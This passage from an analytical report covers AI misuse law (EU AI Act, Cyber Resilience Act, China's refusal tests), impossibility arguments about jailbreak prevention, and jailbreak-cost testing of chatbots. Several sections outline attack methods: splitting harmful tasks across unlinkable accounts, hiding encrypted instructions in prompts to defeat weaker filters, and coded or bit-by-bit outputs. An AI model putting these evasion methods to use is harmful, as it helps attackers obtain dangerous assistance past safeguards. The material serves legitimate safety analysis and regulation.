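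Recital 12 softens "reliably prevent", which still sounds close to a duty of result. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. A recital cannot override an article, but this one is consistent with the words "reasonable and adequate" in Article 5. The rule for general image generators is therefore a demanding duty of care, with a duty to repair safeguards that people have bypassed. It covers jailbreaks by ordinary users more clearly than Article 15 does, because it doesn't depend on who counts as a third party.

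Article 5 also prohibits a "deployer" from using an AI system to make such images. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but does not breach the AI Act. In such cases, the Act relies entirely on the provider's safeguards.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and should have used the Act's existing review procedure for changing its list of prohibited practices. Haste may explain why the article demands reliable prevention while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction, but it does not make the rule impossible to follow.

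### China's test scores

EU law leaves most numerical thresholds to providers and standards bodies, whereas China sets its own for generative AI. China's thresholds appear in TC260-003, a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the document's role in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but compliance matters when a company registers a chatbot for public use.

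Under the 2024 document, a provider keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and tests the model on at least 300 of them. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions tested. This is a duty of result, because the provider's effort does not count, but the required result is a test score. The document's definition of harm includes political content that would be lawful in Europe.

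The threshold is achievable and easy to check, but meeting it does not show that determined users will fail. A model can pass while giving 15 bad answers out of 300, and a user who gets a refusal can try again. If each new wording had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, a user who tried 20 wordings would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker may succeed much more often than the test results suggest.

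China also limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. The provider keeps a second set of at least 500 such questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those used in the test. A chatbot that refused everything would therefore fail, even though it would pass the first test. The EU device rules similarly do not require a safeguard that harms patients more than it helps them.

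### Known vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, but not cars or medical devices. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to make these products available without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The clause itself does not qualify this requirement with terms such as "appropriate" or "as far as possible".

Manufacturers of ordinary software can obey the rule because it covers only flaws that someone has found ("known") and that an attacker could use in practice ("exploitable"). If the CV company wanted to sell its tool as software to install, and an open-source component in the tool had a published flaw that let strangers read the applicants' files, the company would have to update or remove the component first. A careful development process would not be a defence.

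The clause fits language models less well. If the vulnerability is a model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks, it is well known in the field, attackers can exploit it and no provider has fully fixed it. The clause would then keep every such model within the Act's scope off the market. The Cyber Resilience Act gives this broad reading some support, because it defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. On a narrower reading, the vulnerability is one particular jailbreak wording, and the provider can block it and sell the product even though another wording may work the next day.

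Regulators have good reasons to prefer the narrow reading. The requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", so regulators can consider what the product is and how people will use it. The broad reading would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which regulates models that people can jailbreak but does not ban them. The clause would not apply to many chatbots anyway, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover services that people use only through a website.

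In July 2026, lawmakers added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act that links it to the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A provider could therefore satisfy the AI Act's flexible duty on attacks by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which contains a much stricter clause. That clause supports the first premise better than any other EU rule on AI, but only if regulators treat a whole class of possible jailbreaks as a single known vulnerability.

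## Whether misuse can be ruled out in principle

The argument's second premise is that nobody can make a model immune to jailbreaks or any other kind of misuse. Several theorems seem to support this, but each depends on conditions that many products do not meet.

### Three claims about impossibility

"Preventing misuse is impossible" can mean at least three things:

1. No system can resist every attack.
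2. No useful system can resist every attack.
3. Nobody can prove that a useful system resists every attack.

The FDA's statement that no device can be completely secure is close to claim 1, which is false if taken literally. A chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would resist every jailbreak, though nobody would pay for it and it would fail China's test for excessive refusals.

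Claim 2 excludes that chatbot, so the claim depends on what counts as useful. A pocket calculator is useful, and it can't explain how to make a poison either. The claim is plausible only for products that are useful because they do many things for many people, such as general chatbots.

Claim 3 could be true even if claim 2 were false, because a chatbot might have no working jailbreak without anyone being able to establish this. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. A proof doesn't require trying them all. For example, the proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number covers infinitely many pairs. But it does need an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "the motor never runs while the door is open", and "the model never helps a poisoner" isn't exact enough.

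### The same question from a nurse and a poisoner

One argument for claim 2 starts from the fact that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose:

1. A nurse and a poisoner can send a chatbot exactly the same question, such as how much of a heart drug would be dangerous for a frail patient.
2. The chatbot receives only the text.
3. If it receives the same text from both, it has to treat them alike.

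Conclusion: the chatbot either helps the poisoner or fails the nurse.

The reasoning is valid, and it applies to smarter models too, because the missing information isn't in the text. The nurse could add that she is a nurse, but the poisoner can type the same words. Wybitul (2025) makes this point in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* about any context that a system infers from what users write.

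Models that try to infer intent can be erratic. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about setting off fireworks. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports similar inconsistency when the stated intent changes but the task stays the same.

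Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore trained models to consider how safe the answer is instead of guessing what the user wants. The reward for each answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a precise dose scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a general explanation of the drug's risks scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general explanation. This helps the nurse more than a refusal would, but she still doesn't get the dose, because the model treats her and the poisoner alike.

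The best objection is to premise 2, since a provider can find out who is asking. *Structured access* (2022) suggested that a developer who doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing medical text from the training data. Wybitul proposes that a model refuse ambiguous requests by default and answer them only for users who hold the right credentials, such as a biosafety certificate for questions about dangerous viruses. An ordinary identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

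AI companies already reserve some capabilities for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a biology model that the company offers to vetted developers and US government partners.

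Credentials show who somebody is, but not what they intend. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the heart drug and five of them want to poison someone. If 4,000 of the 10,000 can prove they are nurses, doctors or pharmacists, and one of those 4,000 is a poisoner, verification reduces the number of poisoners the chatbot helps from five to one. It also leaves 5,996 honest people without an answer, including relatives who look after a patient at home. Wybitul adds that verification links people's names to their questions and can exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Identity checks make it much easier to help the nurse without helping the poisoner, but they cannot rule out harmful use by an authorised user.

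### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a model can help with a harmful task without ever giving a harmful answer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many harmful tasks consist of parts that are harmless on their own.
2. A useful model has to supply those parts, because honest users need them too.
3. An attacker can ask for each part in a separate conversation.
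4. The attacker knows how to put the parts together.

Conclusion: an attacker can complete such tasks with the help of a model that never breaks its own rules.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case in which fraudsters used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for.

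In the most extreme version of the argument, a model allowed to give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", can still spell out a forbidden text. The attacker asks for the text one binary digit at a time, so a text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 questions. This works only if the model follows complicated instructions reliably and nothing screens those instructions.

Premise 4 is often false, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, any chatbot will supply every letter of the alphabet, but the letters don't help someone who has no recipe to spell out. The argument is strongest for attackers who already understand the task and lack only some of its parts.

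Premise 3 also assumes that nobody connects the conversations. Brown and colleagues recommend monitoring everything an account asks for over time. If the provider can tell which requests belong together, it can refuse the last piece the attacker needs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when the provider can't link the requests.

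Suppose a harmful task has three parts. For each part, one attacker and ten honest users send equivalent requests, from accounts that the provider cannot connect. To be sure of stopping the attacker, the provider has to refuse all 11 requests for at least one part, and ten of those are honest. If it does this only half the time, chosen at random, it refuses five honest requests on average and the attacker succeeds half the time. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitoring method can do better under these conditions. The attacker's lowest possible chance of success is

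1 − B/D

where B is the average number of honest requests the provider refuses and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop the attack for certain. Here that is 1 − 5/10, or 50 per cent.

Attackers succeed more often if they can return under a new name after a refusal. Suppose an attacker needs three parts, and each attempt to get a part has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. With one attempt per part, the attacker gets all three 12.5 per cent of the time. With up to five attempts per part, the chance rises to (1 − 0.5^5)^3, or about 91 per cent.

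These results depend on anonymity. The provider could connect requests by tying every account to one verified person, or deter retries by making new accounts expensive. Sun and colleagues recommend both, but neither would stop two verified people from pooling their answers, or one person from getting different parts from different companies.

A provider that can't connect requests could instead limit how much each answer reveals. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, analyse a system that gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the most revealing answer scores 0.5 on a measure of how much it helps an attacker. If the provider allows an average of 0.05 per question, the system can answer one question in ten. If it allows 0.05 in total over ten independent questions, the system can answer only one in 100. Honest users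 who ask the same questions go unanswered just as often. The paper also proves a more general limit on usefulness, but that limit still allows helpful answers when honest users and attackers want different knowledge.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many providers check prompts with a separate program, a filter, before the model receives them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes a faster filter because one as powerful as the model would be expensive and might need a filter of its own. It also requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, which excludes a filter that blocks everything.

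The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes at least a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The creator knows the two prime numbers that multiply to n and can use them as a shortcut.

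For example, suppose n = 77 and the puzzle is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the creator only has to calculate 2^4 = 16. With a billion squarings and an n hundreds of digits long, the creator's calculation is still short, while everyone else has to do all billion steps. Cryptographers have looked for another shortcut since 1996 without finding one, but nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer would break this version but might not break some newer ones.

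To disguise a harmful instruction, the attacker encrypts it with the solution to such a puzzle. The attacker then writes a prompt using software that normally chooses at random between suitable words, but lets the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted instruction determine the choices instead. The resulting prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't even detect that there is one.

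An obvious objection is that ordinary models don't look for hidden puzzles in their prompts. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that does, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to rely on a low-compute filter when the model comes from an untrusted source. But the theorem shows only that some models cannot be protected in this way, whereas the second premise requires that no model can be protected by any method. A provider can also train the model to refuse, monitor its internal workings or use a more powerful filter, and the theorem covers none of these.

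The provider could also filter the answers. If the hidden instruction asks for a poison recipe, the recipe still has to come out in a form the attacker can read. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem about filtering concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

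An attacker might get around a filter on a model's answers by asking the model to write in a secret code. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) prove that if the attacker may be using any code at all, every harmless-looking answer could be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that must catch them all has to block either everything or nothing. However, the proof covers only filters that check the answer alone. A provider could also check the request, or train the model not to write in codes that users give it.

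### Gödel's theorem and the length of programs

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends this result to guardrails, the rules and filters that are meant to block unacceptable prompts. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards institute. His argument runs:

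1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anybody can make one longer by adding harmless words.
2. A guardrail is a checker that accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof.
3. For every such checker, there is a true statement about an unacceptable prompt that it can never verify.

Conclusion: some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails.

The unverifiable statement in Vassilev's proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is the prompt. The conclusion would follow if the statement were instead "this prompt is unacceptable", which Vassilev uses as an example when he introduces the checker.

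That statement is about how far a text can be compressed. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but most random texts of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed set of rules can't prove that any particular text needs a program longer than a certain limit. Otherwise, a program could search for a proof that some text needs a program longer than a billion bits, and then print that text. The search program would be short, because writing the number one billion takes only 30 bits. It would therefore contradict the proof by printing the text.

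A filter can block prompts without this information. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "poison". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, and for some of them nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that prints them. A simple word search still blocks them all. The theorem applies equally to the chatbot that refuses everything, which still refuses every harmful prompt.

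The proof also assumes that a perfect filter is possible, which its conclusion denies. Its search program goes through every unacceptable prompt up to a given length, then increases the length and repeats. Anyone who can do that can also filter perfectly, by listing all the unacceptable prompts of the same length as a new prompt and checking whether the new prompt is among them.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. This version has the same problem, because the statement is still about program length. Since the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of the unacceptable ones would also be a perfect filter in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody could test so many prompts one by one, but that is a practical limit unrelated to Gödel's work.

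The paper's informal argument is better than its formal one. Vassilev points out that a request to show how people break the encryption banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief, just as the same question could come from a nurse or a poisoner. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is also sound, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, is more relevant to filters. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. A filter that had to decide whether every submitted program was malicious would therefore sometimes fail. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A filter can also refuse every program it can't verify as harmless. It would then block some harmless programs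 but never let a malicious one through, so Rice's theorem rules out perfectly accurate filters without ruling out safe ones.

### Pictures, sensors and certificates

Image classifiers also have impossibility theorems. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) reviews several of them and gives an example of the problem. A network correctly identified a photograph of a golden retriever, but identified the same dog as a cabbage butterfly after Higham changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

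Some theorems show that such adversarial examples are inevitable for pictures with very many pixels, under certain assumptions. The reason is geometrical. On an ordinary globe, only 1 per cent of the surface lies within one hundredth of the radius of the plane through the equator. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. On a sphere in that space, more than 99.9 per cent of the surface lies that close to the equator. If a classifier labelled everything north of the equator a dog and everything south of it a butterfly, a tiny change to almost any picture labelled a dog could make the classifier label it a butterfly.

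However, real photographs are not spread evenly over such a sphere. Most points in that space look like random noise, and the recognisable pictures may form a much smaller set with far fewer dimensions. Higham notes that designers can get round an inevitability theorem by making one of its assumptions false, such as by reducing the number of dimensions the network actually uses. He also reports a theorem that any way of training a network with a fixed design can produce either wrong answers or unstable ones. Stable networks can still exist, because that theorem is about training.

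Higham concludes that legal goals such as robustness are, in a well-defined sense, "mathematically unachievable", and asks lawmakers to define their terms in more detail. The request is reasonable because robustness becomes achievable for many pictures once a rule specifies how large a change the classifier must withstand.

Certified robustness methods provide a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a classifier's answer for a particular picture, whether or not anyone has thought of the attack. One common technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to thousands of copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

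Suppose a car photographs a 30 sign, each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If at least 84 per cent of the noisy copies come out as "30", the guarantee covers every change up to

0.5 × 1 = 0.5

because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its centre. At 97.7 per cent, which corresponds to two standard deviations, the limit is 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Since the percentages come from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at one in 1,000.

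In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini correctly classified and certified 71 per cent of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, at a limit of 0.5. This refutes claim 3 for one narrow kind of attack, since the classifier is useful and the guarantee is mathematical. But the limit is very small. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in a picture, it allows each to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes every colour value under it by half its full range makes a change of size 17, about 35 times the limit.

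Stickers need a different certificate. PatchCleanser, a method published by Princeton researchers in 2021, certified 62 per cent of ImageNet pictures against any single square patch covering up to 2 per cent of the picture. That would include the sticker, but not two stickers on opposite sides of the sign. No certificate shows that the original answer was right, so if the car reads a clean 30 sign as an 80, the method may certify the 80.

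Such certificates also don't help when a forged sensor reading is identical to a genuine one, like the forged glucose reading of 16 sent to the insulin pump. As with the nurse and the poisoner, the maker needs another source of information, such as a second sensor, or has to limit what the pump can do.

### Prevention by narrow design

Limiting what a product can do is the most reliable way to rule out a particular misuse, because the maker doesn't have to recognise the attacker or foresee the method. Microwave ovens have switches that cut the power when the door opens, so no command to the control panel can start the oven with the door open, whether it comes from a child or a hacker. The guarantee holds as long as the switches work and nobody takes the oven apart to bypass them.

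The insulin pump could likewise have a physical cap on corrections instead of one in its software. If its mechanism could deliver only one correction unit a night, even an attacker who controlled all the pump's software could not make it deliver a second. But on a night when the patient's glucose really was 16, the pump could bring it down only to 13.5, and she would have to treat the rest herself.

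Glukhov and colleagues describe an AI system that can return only texts from a list its designers have approved. For example, a hospital might use a language model to answer questions about appointments by choosing one of 40 standard replies. Staff can read all 40 in an afternoon. If the replies, even taken together, contain nothing about poisons, no jailbreak can make the system display a poison recipe.

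An attacker might still try to use the choice of reply as a code, as in the example with "yes" and "no". The hospital could prevent this by replacing the model with a fixed table that links each of, say, 200 permitted questions to one reply. The attacker would then have no model to instruct, but patients would have to choose their question from a menu.

Checking gets harder when a system can take actions as well as answer questions. If it could carry out 200 different commands, staff might have to consider sequences as well as single commands, and there are 8 million possible sequences of three. Blanks in the approved texts can also bring the original problem back. A blank for a date is easy to check, but one for free text could contain anything.

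People can still misuse the function that a narrow product does have. If the tool that ranks job applicants returned only a number for each CV, a recruiter couldn't use it to write threatening letters, but he could still try to use the ranking to discriminate against women.

The maker of a general chatbot can't narrow it this far, because customers pay for its breadth. For such a product, the second premise holds in a limited form. If the chatbot answers anonymous questions that have both honest and harmful uses, it can't help every honest user without also helping some who intend harm. The maker can still rule out particular kinds of misuse by leaving out functions. If the company's email assistant could read messages and draft replies but not send them, a hidden instruction in a brochure could not make it send invoices to a stranger.

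## What testing can show about resistance to misuse

The provider of a general chatbot cannot rule out every misuse by design, so it has to test whether its safeguards work. It can measure how often they fail on a set of requests, or how much time and money an attacker needs to defeat them. The provider needs a further argument to estimate from either figure how much harm people might do with the chatbot.

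### What a clean result proves

Suppose the provider picks 3,000 harmful requests, independently and at random, from the kind it expects to receive, and the chatbot refuses them all. If the true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000

If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in the trials would be about 5 per cent, and it would be smaller at higher rates. A result with no failures therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives the same answer.

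A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million harmful requests. To lower the estimated upper limit on that rate to one in a million, the provider would need 3 million trials without a failure.

The limit is also too low if the trials are not independent. If the 3,000 requests are really 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, and the chatbot responds the same way to every version of a question, the provider has only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

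Test results also depend on how reliably failures are recognised. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, checked its automatic graders against human judgements of 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. With graders like these, 3,000 trials with no detected failures would support an upper limit of about 0.13 per cent on the true failure rate.

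The most serious problem is that the limit applies only to requests chosen the same way as the test requests. Suppose the maker of the face-recognition lock tests it on 3,000 randomly chosen strangers and it opens to none of them. This is good evidence that the lock will stay shut for strangers who happen to walk past the door, but almost no evidence that it will stay shut for a burglar wearing a mask of the resident.

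Similarly, if one wording in a billion gets past a chatbot's safeguards, 3,000 random wordings will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and post it online for others. The provider therefore also needs a red team, a group of testers who look for ways to defeat the safeguards. If they find none, the provider can't use the rule of three to estimate how often the safeguards would fail against real attackers, because neither the testers nor the attackers choose their requests at random.

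### When harmful requests are rare

Even a filter with a known failure rate can be hard to use, because most users are honest. Suppose a filter checks 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it detects 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the others, it stops 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
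|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 99,899,001 |

The filter lets through 10 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only one blocked request in 102 is harmful, so a provider that closed an account after every block would mostly close the accounts of people who made legitimate requests.

The provider could have a slower, more accurate model recheck the blocked requests. If that model released 99 per cent of the legitimate requests and mistakenly released 5 per cent of the harmful ones, the number of legitimate requests blocked would fall to about 1,000, but the number of harmful requests let through would rise from 10 to about 60. This might be worthwhile if the harmful requests were for insulting poems, but far too dangerous if they were for instructions on making a virus.

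A test that contains only harmful requests can't show how safeguards affect honest users. China's test for chatbots therefore limits unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index, launched on 1 December, that also scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks.

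### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the provider adds a second filter that also detects 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the two filters fail independently, the second catches 99 per cent of the 10 requests that the first missed, and on average 0.1 harmful requests in 100 million get through. If both filters miss the same requests, all 10 still get through.

The chance that both filters miss a harmful request is

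chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses what the first missed

The provider has to measure the last figure directly, because it can't be calculated from the second filter's overall detection rate. If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, five harmful requests get through. The second filter also adds false alarms, which would almost double to 200,000 if they were independent too.

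Filters often fail on the same inputs because their makers trained them on similar data. A silicone mask that gets past the camera on a face-recognition lock would probably get past a second camera of the same type, but not a skin sensor. Attackers make shared failures more common by looking for inputs that get past every filter.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, recommends combining several kinds of monitoring because they fail in somewhat different ways. It also notes that research had not yet quantified the benefit of such combinations. FAR.AI's *Model evaluation* page describes an attack that got through several layers of filters. Even so, Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Layers therefore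 seem worth having, but a provider that multiplies their failure rates will probably overestimate its protection.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

Testers can also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. Safes have long had ratings of this kind. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by experts with tools. The rating does not mean that the safe is impossible to open.

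For chatbots, researchers usually measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, finding one took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads AISI's red team, says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. He credits engineering investment, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance.

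AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. This is strong practical evidence for the second premise, that preventing misuse is impossible, at least for those general chatbots. The same tests also show that safeguards can make misuse much harder. A simple pass-or-fail result would hide this, because every system would fail.

Only the first attacker has to do all the work of finding a jailbreak. Someone who spends seven hours finding one can post it online, and until the provider blocks it, others can use it without repeating that work. An attacker can also switch to another model. If three models are equally useful for a crime and cost $50, $5,000 and $50,000 to jailbreak, the attacker needs only $50, even if the cost of jailbreaking the most resistant model doubles.

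### FAR.AI's tests and minimal standard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of jailbreaking leading models from four companies. Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in an area (75 per cent). To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and continued only if it worked on at least four.

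| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. A random test can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who chooses inputs well. The random search was still useful, because it found the two models weakest in largely the same areas as the expert did.

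A newer model was not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company therefore can't assume that a test result for one model applies to its successor.

The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5. A stricter calculation by Timm and colleagues gives $206. It does not count near-identical jailbreaks as fully separate discoveries, and it includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. The models rank in the same order under both calculations. Both figures assume that the attacker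 has FAR.AI's software.

The $14,000 figure relies on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, FAR.AI can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are. An attacker who searched the same way would have to try more than 330 on average. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) described how AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1,200 in labour. FAR.AI may not have tested that model, and hacking tips are easier to get than a universal jailbreak, but the comparison shows how much the price can depend on the attacker.

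FAR.AI also published a minimal standard, under which known or easily discovered versions of the listed techniques should not reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that several developers already use in their products, so a model that fails lacks safeguards that other companies have shown to be practical. Passing shows only that a model resisted the attacks in the test.

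Although the standard has no legal force, this makes it useful for judging whether a provider has met its duty of care. If several competitors already use a defence, a provider will struggle to argue that the defence is impossible or beyond the state of the art.

FAR.AI's tests have other limits. They excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. They covered chat but not agents that can take actions. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker, so what they call a universal jailbreak might still produce instructions that don't work.

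The history of Claude Fable 5 also shows how quickly a test result can change. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model over a cybersecurity jailbreak on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July, after the problem had been addressed. FAR.AI ran its clean test in the week of 13 July. A test in early June might have gone differently, and someone may since have found another way past the safeguards.

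More recent tests use other measures. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to estimate the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the estimate is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and 12 against Neon. A successful attempt may not be a universal jailbreak, so these figures cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

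Models that anyone can download are harder to protect from misuse, because users can run them without the provider's filters and account checks. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards built into one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. Stronger safeguards on other chatbots do little to stop a determined attacker from getting help with any task that this model can do well enough.

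### From test results to a safety case

To decide whether to release a model, a provider has to connect its test results to the harm people could cause with it. A safety case makes this connection with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse.

In the first kind, the developer argues that the model can't help anyone cause severe harm. The evidence comes from substitute tasks, since nobody can ethically ask an amateur to build a biological weapon with the model's help. Testers might instead ask the model questions about how to produce a pathogen. They must try hard to get its best performance, because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools. One research team raised a model's score on a hacking test as much as twentyfold this way.

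Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs the second kind of safety case, which depends on safeguards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Refusal training, monitoring and limits on access make it hard for people to get dangerous help from the model.
2. Security measures prevent attackers from stealing the model and removing its safeguards.
3. A capable red team has tested these safeguards and could not easily defeat them.
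4. People who want to cause severe harm would find it at least as hard as the red team did.

Conclusion: the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable.

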